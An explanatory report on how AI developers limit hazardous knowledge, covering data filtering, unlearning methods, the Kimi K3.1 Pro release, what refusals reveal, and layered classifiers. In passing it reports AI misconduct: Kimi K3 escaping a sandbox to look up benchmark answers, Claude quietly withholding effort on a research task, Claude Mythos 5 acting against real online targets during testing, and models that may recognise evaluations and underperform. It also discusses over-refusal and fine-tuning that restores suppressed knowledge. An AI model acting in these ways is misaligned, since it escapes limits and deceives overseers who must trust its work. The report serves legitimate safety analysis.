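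These experiments measured how well models predict text, not whether they can answer questions or help with a task. Nobody has yet shown how to train a GRAM model to follow instructions without weakening the separation. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production Claude model and says it may never do so. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) used gradient routing in models with up to 32 billion weights, but to remove unwanted behaviour learned after pretraining, not to confine knowledge during pretraining.

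### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

Most developers who want to release a model already have one, and the hazardous knowledge is spread throughout it. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to gather that knowledge into new parts of the network and then remove those parts. Their method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models. These models divide each feed-forward layer into many sub-networks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, for example, has 256 experts per layer and uses eight for each token.

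REX adds eight experts to each layer, copied from the ones the model uses more for hazardous text than for general text. It then weakens the originals and continues training. Hazardous text changes only the new experts, while general text can't use them and changes only the old ones. The router learns to send the two kinds of text to different experts. Training no longer reinforces any hazardous knowledge in the old experts, so that knowledge should fade.

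After the team deleted the new experts, the models still scored 63% to 70% on WMDP biology, so much of the hazardous knowledge remained in the other weights. The team therefore applied RMU to those weights, then fine-tuned the models on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions with the life-science material removed. The table shows accuracy on WMDP biology, where guessing would give 25%.

| Stage | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
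|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| New experts deleted | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| Deleted, then RMU | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| Deleted, then RMU, then fine-tuned | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
| Fine-tuned with new experts attached, then deleted | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |
| RMU alone, then fine-tuned | 78.8% | 81.0% | 71.5% |

Jin and colleagues emphasise the scores of 41% to 55%. To get these scores, the developer puts the new experts back after RMU, fine-tunes the whole model, and deletes the experts again before release. During fine-tuning, the new experts absorb changes that would otherwise revive hazardous knowledge in the rest of the model. This is useful to a developer, but a person who downloads the public model doesn't have those experts, so the scores of 56% to 65% are a better guide to what happens when that person fine-tunes it.

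In Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, fine-tuning brought accuracy back almost exactly to its level before RMU, which suggests that RMU had only suppressed the knowledge that remained after the deletion. The loss from moving and deleting the experts, about a third of the original accuracy above chance, remained after fine-tuning. In a control, deleting the same number of ordinary experts from Intern-S2 left its score at 78.9%, which supports the idea that the new experts held something specific.

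So REX seems to remove part of the knowledge and suppress much of the rest. Even the evidence for partial removal is limited, because biology was deliberately left out of the fine-tuning text, and someone trying to recover the knowledge would include it.

### Making medicine harder to relearn

DETER, Glarou and Jaggi's method, combines filtering with suppression and doesn't reserve any weights. It drops the fifth of the training text with the most medical content and, after every 50 ordinary training steps, takes one suppression step on some of the dropped documents.

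With DETER, the 1-billion-weight model required 2.09 million tokens of medical papers, about 20 times the 100,000 required with filtering alone. The ratio was only 3 for the smallest model, with 113 million weights, and it rose with each increase in size. Applying RMU to the filtered 1-billion-weight model multiplied the requirement by only about 1.5.

Though twenty times larger, 2.09 million tokens is still only about 0.01% of the model's pretraining data, and every method failed within the amount of retraining tested. These counts also can't be compared with the 85 million tokens that Wikipedia's narrow-filter model needed, because Glarou and Jaggi chose the retraining settings that worked fastest, and their unfiltered model was trained on educational web pages, so it may not have been very good at predicting medical papers.

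The extra resistance isn't evidence that more information was removed, because suppression can add information to the weights. Suppose a filter drops every document that gives the WHO's founding date. Nothing in the remaining data would lead the model to treat 1948 differently from 1949. DETER would then train on some of the dropped documents in reverse, making 1948 in particular less probable. The weights would then depend on the true date, so by Deeb and Roger's definition they would contain information that filtering alone had kept out. The model might be slower to learn the date, but only because training had pushed it away from the right answer.

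Glarou and Jaggi leave open whether their models differ in the knowledge they contain or only in how it is organised. A model's performance before retraining can be misleading. In one of their variants, the ordinary steps and the suppression steps shared some of the training algorithm's running averages. The resulting models looked far worse at medicine, but nearly all of that difference disappeared within the first few steps of retraining.

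### Knowledge that doesn't separate cleanly

All of these methods rely on the developer to identify which text belongs to the restricted subject. For the bakery that wants to keep its rye loaf secret, the recipe itself could go into a module, but it depends on how yeast behaves, how acidity affects dough and how long rye flour takes to absorb water. If that background knowledge goes into the general weights, the model keeps much of what it needs to reconstruct the loaf, but if it goes into the module, deleting the module makes the model worse at helping anyone bake bread.

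Hazardous science has the same difficulty. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that harmful and harmless tasks share vocabulary and reasoning, so changes aimed at one also affect the other through shared weights. Better routing can't fully solve this, because both kinds of task need some of the same knowledge. Even the narrow Wikipedia filter, which kept every article on medicine and chemistry, made the model slightly worse at those subjects. Roland and colleagues accept that clean separation may be impossible by any method when a restricted capability overlaps heavily with a wanted one.

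Access control reduces the loss of useful knowledge, since a vetted laboratory can use the model with its virology module on, but it doesn't help a nursing student who has only the public version. GRAM also labeled papers by collection, so all the virology papers went to the virology module, whether or not they contained anything dangerous. The experiment shows that a developer can separate virology from the rest of science, but it didn't test whether a developer can separate dangerous virology from the ordinary kind.

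REX came closer to that problem because it used the papers released with WMDP, and accuracy fell in neighbouring subjects. Intern-S2 scored 85.8% on MMLU's ten biology and health subjects when the team applied only RMU, and 68.2% when it also moved and deleted the experts. Accuracy on all other subjects differed by only one point between the two versions. The deletion withstood fine-tuning better than RMU did, but it also removed far more ordinary biology knowledge.

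## Can a model give hazardous help without having learned the details?

Deleting a virology module removes knowledge of virology from a model's weights, but the model may still be able to answer questions about a virology paper that someone gives it. It might also infer a missing fact from other things it has learned.

### Reading the missing details

Suppose a user pastes an encyclopedia article about the WHO into a conversation with Model B and asks when the organisation was founded. Model B can copy 1948 from the article. The date affects its activations but not its weights, so the next user who asks without supplying the article still can't get the date from Model B.

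Many models can search the web, so the user doesn't have to find the article. A model may even look for answers where it isn't supposed to. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, drew scrutiny in August 2026 after it escaped from a sandbox (an isolated test environment) and looked up a benchmark's answers online.

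In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested how well filtered models use text supplied in the prompt. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on 1,000 abstracts from the biology papers released with WMDP. They asked for questions that an expert could answer from memory and that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. The models answered the questions both "closed-book", with only the questions, and "open-book", with the relevant abstract in the prompt.

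The filtered models did well on the open-book version. The filter had kept biology facts out of their weights, but they had still learned from the rest of their training text how to find answers in a passage. Circuit breaking lowered open-book performance, including in models that also had filtered training data. It disrupts how a model processes a subject, so it can interfere with facts the model has just read as well as facts it has learned. But none of the defences worked when the team both retrained the models and supplied the passage.

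The team adds that if a search tool can find the passage, a person could use the same tool and read it without the model, so the model would offer limited extra help. That argument is fair for this test, since Claude wrote the questions to be trivial for anyone holding the abstract. It is less convincing for a request that draws on twenty papers, some of them contradictory and all using vocabulary the reader doesn't know. A model that could find the papers, compare them and explain the result would do much more than a search engine. The open-book test didn't measure that ability, and a model without much background in the subject might be bad at it.

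A closed model's ability to use supplied text can be an advantage. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could keep dual-use material in a database and connect the model to it only for trusted users. Everyone would use the same weights, and a vaccine researcher would get the extra material as text. This doesn't work for an open-weight model, because its developer can't control what text other people supply to it.

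### Working out what no document states

A filter can drop every sentence that states a fact and still leave enough for a model to work the fact out. A model that has learned that a falling object's time in the air is √(2*h*/*g*), where *h* is the height in metres and *g* is about 9.8, can calculate that a ball dropped from 20 metres lands after about two seconds, without a document about that particular ball. The year the WHO began can't be calculated from a physics formula, but an article might mention that the organisation celebrated its 75th anniversary in 2023. A filter that searched for "1948" would miss that article.

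Weak hints can also add up. Imagine 100 documents that each report one toss of the same coin. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, a single head is only 1.4 times as likely as it would be from a fair coin, so it says almost nothing. If 70 of the 100 tosses are heads, the combined evidence for the biased coin over a fair one is

1.4⁷⁰ × 0.6³⁰ ≈ 3,700

to 1. A classifier that reads one document at a time would find nothing in any of them about a biased coin.

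In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models combine hints in this way. They fine-tuned a model on the distances between known cities and an unnamed one, identified only by a code. The model could identify the city as Paris and use that conclusion to answer other questions about it, without writing out any reasoning. Models trained on individual coin tosses could determine whether the coin was biased. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and with more complicated patterns.

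The Paris experiment may make the problem look worse than it is. The model already knew a great deal about Paris, including where it is, and only had to connect the code to the city. If a filter has removed a hazardous detail altogether, the model has nothing familiar to connect the hints to. The fine-tuning text also consisted entirely of relevant distances, whereas hints about a filtered subject would be scattered through a huge amount of unrelated text.

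*The Two-Hop Curse* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) found a clearer limit. The researchers taught models pairs of invented facts in separate documents, such as who a person's spouse is and where that spouse was born. The models did no better than chance when they had to say immediately where the person's spouse was born, but they could answer if they first wrote out the spouse's name. Models that reason at length before replying are now common, so this limit probably offers less protection than it did in 2024.

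Neither experiment involved hazardous subjects, and the evidence from filtered models is mixed. When the answer options were hidden, the model trained with the strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* scored no better than chance, so it hadn't inferred the missing details from the rest of biology. But the model was fairly small, and the test didn't let it reason in writing. In the GRAM experiments, larger models did better than smaller ones on subjects left out of their training. General knowledge may have helped them, but relevant text that the labels missed may also have helped.

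These cases also differ under Deeb and Roger's definition of removal. If the training text contains enough hints to work out the WHO's founding date, the weights will still depend on that date, so the filter has failed to keep the information out even if it removed every document that states it. The definition isn't meant for answers like the ball's falling time, which anyone who knows the physics can calculate. Stopping a model from reaching such an answer would require removing its knowledge of the physics or its ability to reason with it.

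### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI tried to limit a skill instead of a set of facts. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* introduced the model in October 2026 as a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the training that follows pretraining. Much of the post-training was reinforcement learning on tasks from hundreds of fields, including programming.

The model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as post-training increased. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), a commentary on the announcement, explains that Moonshot traced this to security material in the data for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning, and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning itself. The company removed both for the version it planned to release and kept the general coding tasks. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026),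 Moonshot did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

Moonshot compared the two versions on its own test, in which a model tries to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software in a controlled environment. It also tested Kimi K3 and an open-weight model from DeepSeek, another Chinese company.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
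| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, with the security data | 90.5% |

The version with the security data beat K3 by 57.2 percentage points, and leaving the data out removed 9.5 of those points, or about a sixth. That comparison probably understates the effect of the data, because a model that already solves most of the tasks has little room to improve. Without the data, the model failed twice as many tasks, 19% instead of 9.5%. Leaving the data out reduced the gain in the logarithm of the odds of success (tasks solved divided by tasks failed) by just over a quarter, so most of the improvement remained by either measure.

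The most likely explanation is that exploiting a flaw relies heavily on ordinary programming ability. Repairing software and attacking it both require understanding what the code does, noticing where it departs from what its author intended, and testing a guess about why. A model can therefore learn these abilities from harmless repair work even if its developer removes all training material about attacks.

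Small gains in general reliability can also produce a large jump on long tasks. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right and has the same chance of success at each step. At 90% per step, it completes 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of the tasks. At 98%, it completes 82%, and it could improve that much without learning anything new about security. These figures are invented, and in practice a model can often go back and correct a mistake. On Moonshot's internal test of long programming tasks, K3.1 Pro scored 61.2% and K3 55.95%, a much smaller difference than on the exploit test.

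Software also makes it easy to discover missing details by trial and error. A model can run a program, read the error message and try something else within a few seconds. A model without a laboratory can't do this in biology. Filtering might therefore protect more against misuse of biology than against misuse of programming, because some biological details can come only from experiments or from published accounts of them.

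### What the exploit test leaves open

The comparison doesn't prove that K3.1 Pro's remaining skill came from general coding alone. Moonshot started from Kimi K3, which could already solve a third of the tasks, and removed security material only from later stages of training. Security knowledge from K3's original pretraining would still have been in the weights, and more programming practice could have made the model better at using it. Telling these explanations apart would require a model trained with security material filtered out from the start.

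Maier takes the result as evidence that hacking ability emerges from general training data. But the version that scored 90.5% had been trained on security tasks, so its score is poor evidence for that claim. The 81% score is better evidence, though the reservation about K3's pretraining still applies.

Because Moonshot designed the test and hasn't published it, outsiders can't check how closely its tasks resemble the data the company removed. If the removed material covered the same kinds of flaw as the test, the 9.5-point drop might overstate the loss of skill on other kinds. If Moonshot's search missed much of the relevant material, a more thorough removal might have had a larger effect. According to Maier, the model also received the program's source code and a short hint, so a high score doesn't show that it could find a flaw in unfamiliar software without help. The test also doesn't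 show how quickly someone with the weights could restore the lost skill by training the model on security data again.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since run the released model on three new cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for testing attacks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that it was the first open-weight model to match Anthropic's closed model from June 2026. Neither model completed the institute's hardest range. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since June, so these results support Moonshot's statement that K3.1 Pro is behind the best closed models. They also confirm that the model remained very capable after the removal, but they can't show how much difference the removal made, because Moonshot released only one of the two versions.

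Moonshot argues that releasing the model's weights helps more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that rarely get a security review. This argument doesn't depend on making the model harmless. The company set its limit by what other models could already do, and by its own count DeepSeek's open model scored higher. Such a limit rises whenever a competitor releases a stronger model.

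### The dispute over filtering

Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards against misuse at Anthropic, explained in 2026 why the company had decided that filtering wasn't the right way to keep its models from helping with chemical and biological weapons. Wei granted that filtering is appealing because if a model doesn't know about a dangerous subject, its developer has less to fear from people who get around its refusals or steal its weights.

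But Anthropic had found that removing only information directly related to these weapons had relatively small effects on what models could do. Wei expected the problem to get worse as models did more of their own research with tools. The company had also tried filtering data that teaches this kind of research, but that didn't provide enough assurance. Broader filtering had mixed results. Wei thought more work could have improved the results, but probably only by removing a very wide range of biology and chemistry, which would make the models much less useful to scientists. Anthropic preferred classifiers that screen conversations, partly because it could update them when people found new ways to get around them.

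Kyle O'Brien, who co-led *Deep Ignorance*, replied that the account was useful but left out the details needed to judge it. Wei hadn't said how much harmless biology knowledge the filtered models lost for a given reduction in dangerous ability, or whether the filter was a simple word list or more careful. It was also unclear whether the tests resembled textbook questions or realistic tasks, and whether Anthropic had run all the experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones. O'Brien asked in particular whether the company had replaced the documents it removed. In *Deep Ignorance*, adding extra documents on general biology had prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge.

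*Deep Ignorance* and Wei may disagree less about the facts than it seems. *Deep Ignorance* measured whether small models could answer questions about biology, and filtering lowered their scores a great deal. Wei asked whether filtering would stop a far more capable model with tools from giving useful help. A filter could pass the first test and fail the second, since a strong model can look up what it lacks and reason about the rest. But Anthropic's own published experiment reduced hazardous knowledge without a significant loss in harmless science, and Wei's more pessimistic conclusion rests on results that nobody outside the company can examine.

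O'Brien also proposed a way to reduce the harm to science. A company could pretrain one model on filtered text and then make two versions. Nearly everyone would use the ordinary version, while registered users, such as biologists, would get one trained further on the material the filter removed. This has the same purpose and drawbacks as switching GRAM's modules on and off, but it needs only standard training methods.

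Filtering probably adds little to a closed model if the developer already screens its inputs and outputs. Screening that can stop the model from explaining a hazardous paper it has just found can presumably also stop it from reciting the same facts from memory. Filtering would still offer some protection if the screening failed or someone stole the weights. The argument against filtering is weak for open-weight models, as O'Brien pointed out, because they run without the developer's screening. Filtering can make those models less dangerous, though it can't remove everything that makes a capable model useful to an attacker, such as K3.1 Pro's programming skill.

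Measuring how the effects of filtering change as models grow would provide better evidence. O'Brien said EleutherAI and another research group, Geodesic Research, wanted to do this but lacked the computing power, and would be delighted if Anthropic published any such results.

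## What does a refusal show, and what must other safeguards do?

Kimi K3.1 Pro kept most of its skill at exploiting software after Moonshot left security data out of the model's later training. A developer in that position still needs the model to refuse some requests and must decide how much to rely on those refusals.

### What can be inferred from a refusal

Models A and B both decline to say when the WHO was founded. Suppose that before asking, an observer thinks a model is as likely to know the date as not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives

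odds that it knows, after a refusal = odds before × P(refusal if it knows) / P(refusal if it doesn't know)

If models that know the date and models that don't both refuse 98% of the time, the ratio of the two refusal rates is 1, and an observer can't learn from a refusal whether the model knows the date.

A refusal could even be slight evidence that the model knows. Developers have more reason to train refusals on a subject if tests show that the model can help with it. Suppose they trained refusals into 90% of the models that know the date and 60% of those that don't, and that only trained models refuse. A refusal would then raise the observer's estimate of the chance that the model knows the date from 50% to 60%. These figures are invented, and the real effect is probably smaller, because a developer may well give its weak models the same refusal training as its strong ones.

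A refusal shows that the model declined a particular request in a particular wording. With a hosted model, it may not show even that, because another program may have handled the request. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that when a classifier flags a biology request to Claude Fable 5, a less capable model, Claude Opus 5, answers instead. A weak answer could then reflect what Opus 5 knows and reveal nothing about Fable 5.

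Test scores can at least put limits on how much a model knows about the questions it refuses. GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on OpenAI's tacit-knowledge test with refusals counted as wrong and 90% with them counted as right, so it would have scored between 63% and 90% if it had answered every question. The two scores also imply that it refused about 27% of the questions and got 86% of the others right (63 out of every 73). If it knew the refused questions equally well, its full score would also be 86%. But the refused questions were presumably the ones that sounded most dangerous, and Astra may have known them better or worse than the rest.

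### Why refusals are still useful

Some people who ask for dangerous information are curious, angry or joking, and won't try very hard to get it. A refusal will stop many of them. If a model refuses 98% of requests for dangerous information, it still answers 20,000 in every million. That refusal rate greatly reduces casual misuse, but it is a poor defence against someone who needs only one answer.

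A developer can also make refusals depend on context. The bakery with the secret rye recipe could let its assistant give the recipe to its own bakers but refuse everyone else. If the recipe were removed from the weights, even the bakers would have to look it up elsewhere. Similarly, a vaccine laboratory would lose the model's help with virology if that knowledge were removed.

People can exploit this flexibility by lying about the context. *Position*, a 2026 paper on controlling what models can do, argues that developers should therefore separate two goals they usually train for together: following people's values, which often depends on the situation, and setting hard limits that hold in every situation, such as never giving detailed guidance on making pathogens more lethal. The paper counts refusal training as suppression and recommends enforcing the hard limits at several points, from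 the training data to the software around the finished model. That seems right for the few requests with no legitimate purpose. Most dual-use questions do have one, so a hard limit on them would turn away many people with good reasons for asking.

### Partial answers

Instead of answering fully or refusing, a model can give a partial answer, which covers the harmless part of a question and leaves out the details that would make the answer dangerous. If a customer asks the bakery's assistant how to make the rye loaf, it could explain how a sourdough starter works and why rye dough is sticky, but withhold the proportions and timings. This is attractive for dual-use questions because students get an explanation and the model doesn't have to determine who is a student.

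Sending flagged requests to Opus 5 is a cruder way to get a similar result. The user still gets an answer, but it is less detailed because Opus 5 is less capable.

A partial answer is even harder to interpret than a refusal. If the model doesn't say that it left something out, the user can't tell whether it withheld the missing information or never knew it. *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on Anthropic's August disclosures, describes an example from the company's own research. Anthropic asked Claude to look for new kinds of training data that make models misbehave. Claude improved existing methods but held back from inventing new ones, and staff found out three days later, when they read its notebooks. Mowshowitz thinks Claude may have had good reason to hold back, but should have been free to refuse openly.

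Partial answers, like refusals, leave the information in the weights. Someone could collect harmless-looking pieces over many conversations, so partial answers work best where the developer can look at several conversations together.

### Measuring what lies behind refusals

Developers test a helpful-only version of a model to find out what the refusing version could do. They typically start from the same pretrained weights and train the model to assist with everything, leaving out the examples and rewards that would teach it to refuse. Staff then test it for hazardous capabilities in a controlled setting. Wrong answers from this version are much more likely to reflect a lack of knowledge or skill. FAR.AI's comparison of Llama models with and without refusals was based on the same idea.

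Outside evaluators often test models with only some of their safeguards removed. In July 2026, the UK's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared Kimi K3 with closed American models on cyber tasks. They had the American models' system-level safeguards switched off to reduce refusals and measure the models' maximum capabilities. Switching off a classifier doesn't change a model's weights, so the model can still refuse because of its training, and its scores may understate what it can do.

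Even a helpful-only score is a lower bound on what the model can do, because evaluators may give it too little time or the wrong tools, or it might recognise the test and deliberately do badly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models might have stronger covert capabilities, and might recognise evaluations more often, than the company believes.

Tests without safeguards carry their own risks. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security specialist's reading of the same document, reports that AISI ran one cyber challenge 122 times in late July on several models with internet access. In ten of the runs, a model took action against real targets online. Claude Mythos 5, tested without its normal safeguards, took 17 of the 19 actions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company has asked outside testers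 to agree to certain precautions if they work with unreleased models whose cyber safeguards are weaker than usual.

### One set of weights, two results

A developer should report capabilities and safeguards separately, because models with the same weights can have different safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, for example, have identical weights. Fable 5 is open to the public and has classifiers that block a wider range of requests, while Anthropic restricts Mythos 5 to invited organisations.

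In the *Claude Fable 5* system card, Anthropic bases its judgement about chemical and biological weapons on the model without safeguards. It treats that model as able to help with known weapons (CB-1) but not as having reached its threshold for new ones (CB-2), though it says the second judgement was much less clear than for earlier models.

The system card reports cyber results for each version. Mythos 5 is far better than an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, at tasks such as developing exploits. Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8, because its classifiers detect cyber requests and pass them to Opus 4.8. Fable 5's score therefore shows what a customer can get, but it understates what a thief could get from the stolen weights. Mythos 5's score is the right one for judging that risk.

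Neither score measures how well the classifiers hold up against someone trying to get past them. The system card's evidence on that comes from red-teaming, in which people inside and outside the company attack the safeguards to find weaknesses.

Outsiders must take much of this on trust because few can test a model without its safeguards. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examines Anthropic's finding on chemical and biological risk for a later model. The reviewers object that the finding relies largely on subjective evidence and that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of the information it keeps private. They want a third party to check the main claims.

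Laws and codes could require developers to state whether a safeguard removes a capability or only suppresses it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all concern how developers of the most capable models document severe risks, but it isn't clear that any of them requires this. Without such a statement, a safety document could list refusal training and data filtering side by side, and a reader might not realise that only the filtering was meant to keep information out of the weights.

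### Safeguards around a hosted model

The developer of a hosted model can add protection that doesn't depend on the model's judgement, most directly a classifier. Anthropic built one to detect concerning conversations about nuclear weapons with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which supplied a list of warning signs it could share without revealing secrets. In a test on several hundred artificial conversations, the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning ones and flagged none of the harmless ones. It labelled 96.2% of all the conversations correctly.

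Those three figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the test conversations were concerning, whereas in real use almost all conversations are harmless. If the test had 300 conversations, about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations would have a 45% chance of flagging none of those 80. In real use the classifier did raise false alarms, for example when events in the Middle East led people to ask about nuclear weapons. A second tool, which reviews flagged conversations together, identified these as discussion of the news.

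A developer can change a classifier without touching the main model. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, because it didn't yet have a more precise classifier and didn't want to hold the model back from everyone else. It spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules and retraining it, and in August 2026 released a version that cut biology-related fallbacks to Opus 5, a weaker model, by about 85% in its tests. People could now ask Fable 5 to interpret lab results or explain symptoms. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, so over-refusal still kept the scientists with the most use for Fable 5 from using it for professional biology research.

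Vetted access is meant to help those scientists. Anthropic lets some users work without the blocking classifiers after staff have checked that their organisation is legitimate, follows the company's policies and has good information security. It also runs a programme that gives verified life scientists more permissive safeguards for biology.

Monitoring can reveal patterns that a single request doesn't. Someone planning an attack might ask a hundred questions that are each ordinary. Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days so that it can compare requests over time, though some customers chose its service partly because it kept none of their data. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes cases of misuse of its models between December 2025 and August 2026. These cases show that people do get harmful work out of models with refusal training,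 but not how many other cases went unnoticed.

How much these layers add depends on whether they fail on the same requests. Suppose refusal training and a classifier each stop 95% of harmful requests. If their mistakes are unrelated, 25 in every 10,000 harmful requests get past both. If the classifier misses exactly the requests that the model misses, 500 get through and the classifier adds nothing. The real number is probably somewhere in between, because a harmful request that looks innocent will often get past both.

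### Eleven months without biology classifiers

Layers of safeguards can also fail together when one setting controls them. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes such a failure, based on the company's own account. From May 2025 to April 2026, on the platforms where contractors talk with Anthropic's models and give feedback for training, a setting intended only for internal use disabled the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. It also disabled the record of what they would have flagged, so nothing reached a reviewer. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges.

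Some protection remained, since the flag controlled software that runs alongside the models and would not have removed refusal training from their weights. It's hard to judge how much that helped, because contractors who give feedback may be working with versions whose safety training isn't finished. Outside vendors had also vetted the contractors, but many vendors lacked screening that could stop even the less sophisticated groups Anthropic worries about. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 a member of such a group could probably have got a job at one of these vendors. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models, not just rate prepared answers.

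Anthropic still had transcripts, so it could search them afterwards. It had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message a person sent in those months, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these. Of the other 440, all but 62 came from people whose job was to test the safeguards. According to the security specialist, the company found no evidence of concerning misuse in those 62.

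That is reassuring, though the search could find only what Sonnet 5 recognised as harmful. Anthropic's case also rests on the view that a person would need weeks of repeated help to get much closer to a biological weapon. Mowshowitz agrees that long-term help is the greater risk but thinks a single conversation could matter to someone stuck on one problem. If he is right about that, a few missed transcripts would be more serious than Anthropic's argument implies.

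In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low", but in August it retroactively changed that rating to "low". The February rating had assumed that the classifiers were running on traffic where they weren't. Mowshowitz reports that the company's main worry is that similar gaps may exist elsewhere, and agrees that this is the right concern. Anthropic could at least find and close this gap, because the models were running on systems it controlled.

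### Kimi K3 and open weights

AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 on July 23, 2026, shortly before Moonshot was due to release the weights. They reported that the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or carry out attacks in their tests. Refusals therefore hid little of what this model could do.

Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models. In one test, which simulated a company network where a full attack takes 32 steps, Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average and completed the attack once in ten attempts. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. The network was an easy target, with no defenders and a deliberate way in.

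The comparison shows what the models can do rather than what an ordinary user can get from them, because the American models had their system-level safeguards off and the public versions have them on. Kimi K3's result is closer to what anyone can get. For a company worried about unskilled attackers, a weaker model that complies could be a bigger problem than a stronger one that the attackers can't use freely.

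Moonshot has since released the weights. TechInformed reports that the licence requires certain businesses that sell access to the model to make a separate agreement with Moonshot, and larger products to display its branding. These conditions don't apply to organisations that use the model only internally. Even a stricter licence would be hard to enforce against someone running the model privately, who could also train away any refusals.

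The remaining protection has to come from changes to the weights before release or from defences outside the model. In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026) quotes AISI's warning that defenders have "a short window to prepare" before today's most advanced cyber capabilities become available without the same safeguards. Organisations can use that time to repair their software and limit what an intruder could reach.

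A closed model can end up in the same position if someone steals it. Anthropic designed its current security to protect against criminal groups, activists and corporate spies. It doesn't claim it can stop the most sophisticated insiders or state attackers, and believes no other leading developer can either. It expects theft to become more attractive as it closes the easier ways of using its models without safeguards. A thief who got the weights of Fable 5 would have the full capability of Mythos 5, with refusal training but none of the classifiers.
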